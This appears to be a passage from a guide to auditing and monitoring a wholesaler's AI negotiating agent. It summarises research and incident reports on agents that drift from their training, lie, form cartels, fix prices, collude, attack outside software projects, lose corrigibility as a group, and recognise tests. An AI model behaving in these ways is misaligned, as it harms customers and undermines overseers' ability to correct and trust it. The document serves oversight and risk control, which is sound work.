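An agent that remembers which actions were rewarded can drift from its training without any change to its weights. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the effects of two common training methods last when an agent's later experience rewards it for departing from its training. The first method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the average.

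Han and colleagues tested individual agents on maths problems. Writing code deducted 0.7 units from an agent's reward, and reasoning without code deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the agent would get an easy problem right either way, skipping the code doubles its net reward from 0.5 to 1.0. On a hard problem, writing code increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use code. They then gave the model up to five easy problems, with a running record of its rewards, before testing it on 157 hard ones.

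| Model | Used code on hard problems, with no easy ones first and after five | Hard problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |

Both methods raised the starting rate of code use by 12 to 14 points, but neither stopped it from falling. Han and colleagues suggest that strong training can make the collapse worse, since the trained models ended up solving fewer problems than the untrained one. That difference could be chance, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points. It's also unclear how far the agents went wrong, because those that saw the paper's sample prompt may have had good reason to give up code. The prompt offers 1.2 units for any correct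 answer, so code would have to raise accuracy by 42 points to be worthwhile on a hard problem.

In the main group test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. Everyone saw all the choices and the result before the next round. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. (These figures match 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, so they are rough.)

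The protection then wore off when the threshold was two or four, as early successes drew in more agents each round. In one run of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. With a threshold of six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell almost to zero.

"Collusion" is a strange name for what the sample prompt describes, which is investing in a shared pool that benefits everyone if it succeeds. No rule forbids this. Everyone gains once four agents invest, so an agent that expects five others to invest again earns nothing extra by joining them. The agents that switched to investing seem to have copied a success more than they pursued a profit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation than about greed, but imitation would still be a problem if an honest agent were surrounded by agents that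 succeed by lying.

The effect of DPO did last in a second group test, where eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number such as a city's noise limit. Some had instructions to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini agents abandoned their roles more often as the rounds passed, while the DPO-trained agents rarely did. Their training examples came from every round of earlier bargaining, so they had already seen the kind of experience that led the others to abandon their roles. This may be why the effect lasted, though nobody has tested this. A buyer could ask the seller whether training included long histories in which bad behaviour had benefited the agent.

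All of these agents learned through text in the model's context, so clearing that text should undo the change. The wholesaler can let its agent remember facts about customers, such as which ovens they own, without letting it record winning tactics as the self-rewriting bidders did. If the seller retrains the model's weights on live conversations, the wholesaler needs to audit the agent again as if it were new.

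### When the seller replaces the model

Sellers upgrade their models often, and a newer model may treat partners quite differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen of the models, mostly small ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, usually five times per pairing. The other nine, which were larger, played only the scripted opponents, once each.

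The models played competitive and coordination games similarly, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The rates also moved in opposite directions at different companies.

| Line of small models | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano (GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Google Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

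In Affonso's paper, cooperation fell about eightfold between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, a drastic change for a company expecting an ordinary upgrade. Affonso warns that this upgrade would produce a model that defects 33 times as often, but the paper's own figures contradict this. The 33-fold change was a fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Defection between those two models roughly doubled, from 49.7% to 98.5%.

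An average can also stay the same while the behaviour behind it changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost equal rates overall, 69.0% and 70.9%. But in the tenth and last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 58.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. A buyer whose agent will meet most customers only once needs the last-round rate, because those customers won't have a later round in which to retaliate either.

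Newer versions can improve as well. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, describes Claude models that lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a simulated vending business. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

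The models in Affonso's study are no longer new, and they played bare games with a known number of rounds, so their scores don't predict how the wholesaler's agent will behave. The study does show that neither the developer's name nor the previous version's record reliably predicts how the next version will behave, so a buyer should treat a new model as a new agent. The contract should name the exact version and require the seller to give notice of any change and keep the old version running until the buyer has run the same tests on both. If the sandbox training is in an adapter, the seller will probably have to repeat it for the new model.

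### When the surrounding agents change

Anderson's review covers three incidents. OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs, and the model tried to attack an outside software project. A hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage.

From these incidents, Anderson concludes that a group can lack safety properties that each member has. One such property is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show mathematically in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are corrigible individually can stop being corrigible as a group once each takes the others' choices into account. The incidents are weaker evidence than this mathematical result, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring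 for the evaluation and used models with weaker refusals, and Anderson thinks the agents that found one another were probably already misbehaving.

In controlled comparisons, some models behaved less ethically in teams than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters scored the teams' consulting proposals 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Agents with narrow assignments dropped concerns not written into their part of the job, and some stopped emailing colleagues who objected. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed in consulting and in a hospital task but persisted in a news recommendation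 task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low even alone. If the wholesaler later connects its negotiating agent to a pricing agent and a delivery agent, it should audit them as a team.

Agents owned by different companies can cause trouble without any such connection. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny through a public list when they didn't. If a rival wholesaler licensed the same agent, restaurants might pay more for ovens even though each company's copy had passed its audit.

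Changes in an agent's surroundings can also change which behaviour is rewarded. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer boats will turn back next time. An agent that is honest only as a strategy could respond in the same way. In the earlier sales example, lying stopped being profitable once customers detected more than 5% of lies. Suppose human customers detect 8%, and then half of them hand their buying to software that detects none. Average detection falls to 4%, and lying becomes profitable again.

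### A release plan for the wholesaler

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, sort deployments by who governs the agents involved. One organisation may control them all, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet in the open with nobody in charge. At each step outward, the deploying company can enforce less by itself. A cautious release therefore starts with the fewest outside parties and adds them gradually. The wholesaler's plan, again with made-up figures, looks like this:

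| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | Writes replies that a salesperson checks and sends | Drafts contain no more false promises than the audit's replays did |
| Small release | Negotiates alone with experienced buyers, in 200 conversations a month, all reviewed | No serious failure, and no customer group does worse than in the audit |
| Wide release | Negotiates with all experienced buyers, with 2,000 conversations reviewed each month | None; this is the normal state |
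| Customers' agents | Deals with purchasing software | A separate audit with such software as the partner |

The small release is better at limiting damage than at finding problems. If 1% of conversations normally contain a false claim, 200 conversations should produce about two. Six or more would be suspicious, but the wholesaler would see that many in only 56% of months even if the true rate had tripled.

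The checks after release have to use the same measures as the audit, or the wholesaler can't compare the results. It keeps the same definition of a false promise and the same judge model, with people checking what the model flags. It also still reports overcharging separately from deals that benefit both sides. It picks conversations for review at random. Each month it also reruns a fixed set of private audit scenarios on the live agent, with whatever memory the agent has by then. These reruns help locate the cause of a change.

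| Fixed scenarios | Live conversations | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | Worse | The agent has changed |
| Same | Worse | The customers, or the agents they use, have changed |
| Worse | Same | The agent has changed in a way that current customers don't bring out |

An agent that recognises the fixed scenarios as tests could also produce the middle pattern, so the wholesaler regularly replaces some of the scenarios and runs the old and new scenarios together once.

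### How many flagged conversations should raise an alarm

Suppose software checks every delivery date, and people confirm that 1% of reviewed conversations contain a false claim of some kind. If 2,000 conversations are reviewed each month, the wholesaler expects 20 such cases. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching any particular count.

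| Alarm at | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a rise to 1.5% within the month | Catches a rise to 2% within the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 cases | 5.2% | 47% | 67% | 98% |
| 30 cases | 2.1% | 23% | 52% | 96% |
| 32 cases | 0.8% | 9% | 38% | 92% |
| 35 cases | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 81% |

The wholesaler sets its alarm at 32 cases a month. If nothing changes, it will get a false alarm less than once in ten years on average, and the alarm will catch a doubling of the rate in the first month about nine times out of ten. The alarm is much worse at catching a slow rise, so the wholesaler also adds up each quarter's cases and sets a second alarm at 80, compared with the 60 it expects. This second alarm is false in about 0.8% of quarters and catches a steady rate of 1.5% about 87% of the time.

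As in the audit, the cases may not be independent, because copies of one agent tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their work. If an ambiguous line in a new price list misleads the agent once, it will probably mislead the agent in every conversation about that oven. Such clusters could easily double the variance, and the alarm at 32 would then go off falsely in about one month in twenty. The wholesaler should read the cases before reacting, and count those with a single cause both individually and as one case.

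The baseline is uncertain too. If the 1% comes from 20 cases in one month's 2,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%. At 1.5%, the alarm would sound in 38% of months without any change in the agent. Several months of data give a more reliable baseline, provided the wholesaler then keeps it fixed. A baseline updated with the latest results would shift along with a slow decline, so the decline would never trigger the alarm.

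### When to audit again, and when to withdraw

An alarm stops any expansion and starts an investigation. The wholesaler reads the cases, reruns the fixed scenarios, and orders a new audit if it can't trace the rise to something harmless. Some events should trigger a new audit, or at least the affected part of it, before any numbers move:

- The seller changes the model, retrains it or alters the tools it can use.
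- The wholesaler rewrites the prompt, switches on a memory or connects the agent to other agents.
- The agent starts dealing with a new kind of customer, or more than one conversation in twenty turns out to be with software.
- A competitor starts using the same agent.

The wholesaler needs to write down separate conditions for withdrawing the agent before release, when nobody depends on it yet. It will withdraw the agent if the upper estimate for the rate of false promises passes the audit's limit of 4%, which happens at about 66 confirmed cases in 2,000 conversations. It will also withdraw the agent after a single serious event, such as an agreement on prices with a competitor's agent or an attempt to avoid monitoring, and whenever it can't tell which version is running.

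Being able to withdraw the agent takes preparation. Salespeople have to stay practiced enough to take over the negotiations, and somebody has to know which promises the agent has made but not yet kept. The wholesaler should rehearse the shutdown with every connected agent running, because a test on one agent may not show how the group responds. Before restarting the agent, the wholesaler should clear its memory and any shared notes, since a fresh copy that reads them could pick up the old habits within a few rounds.
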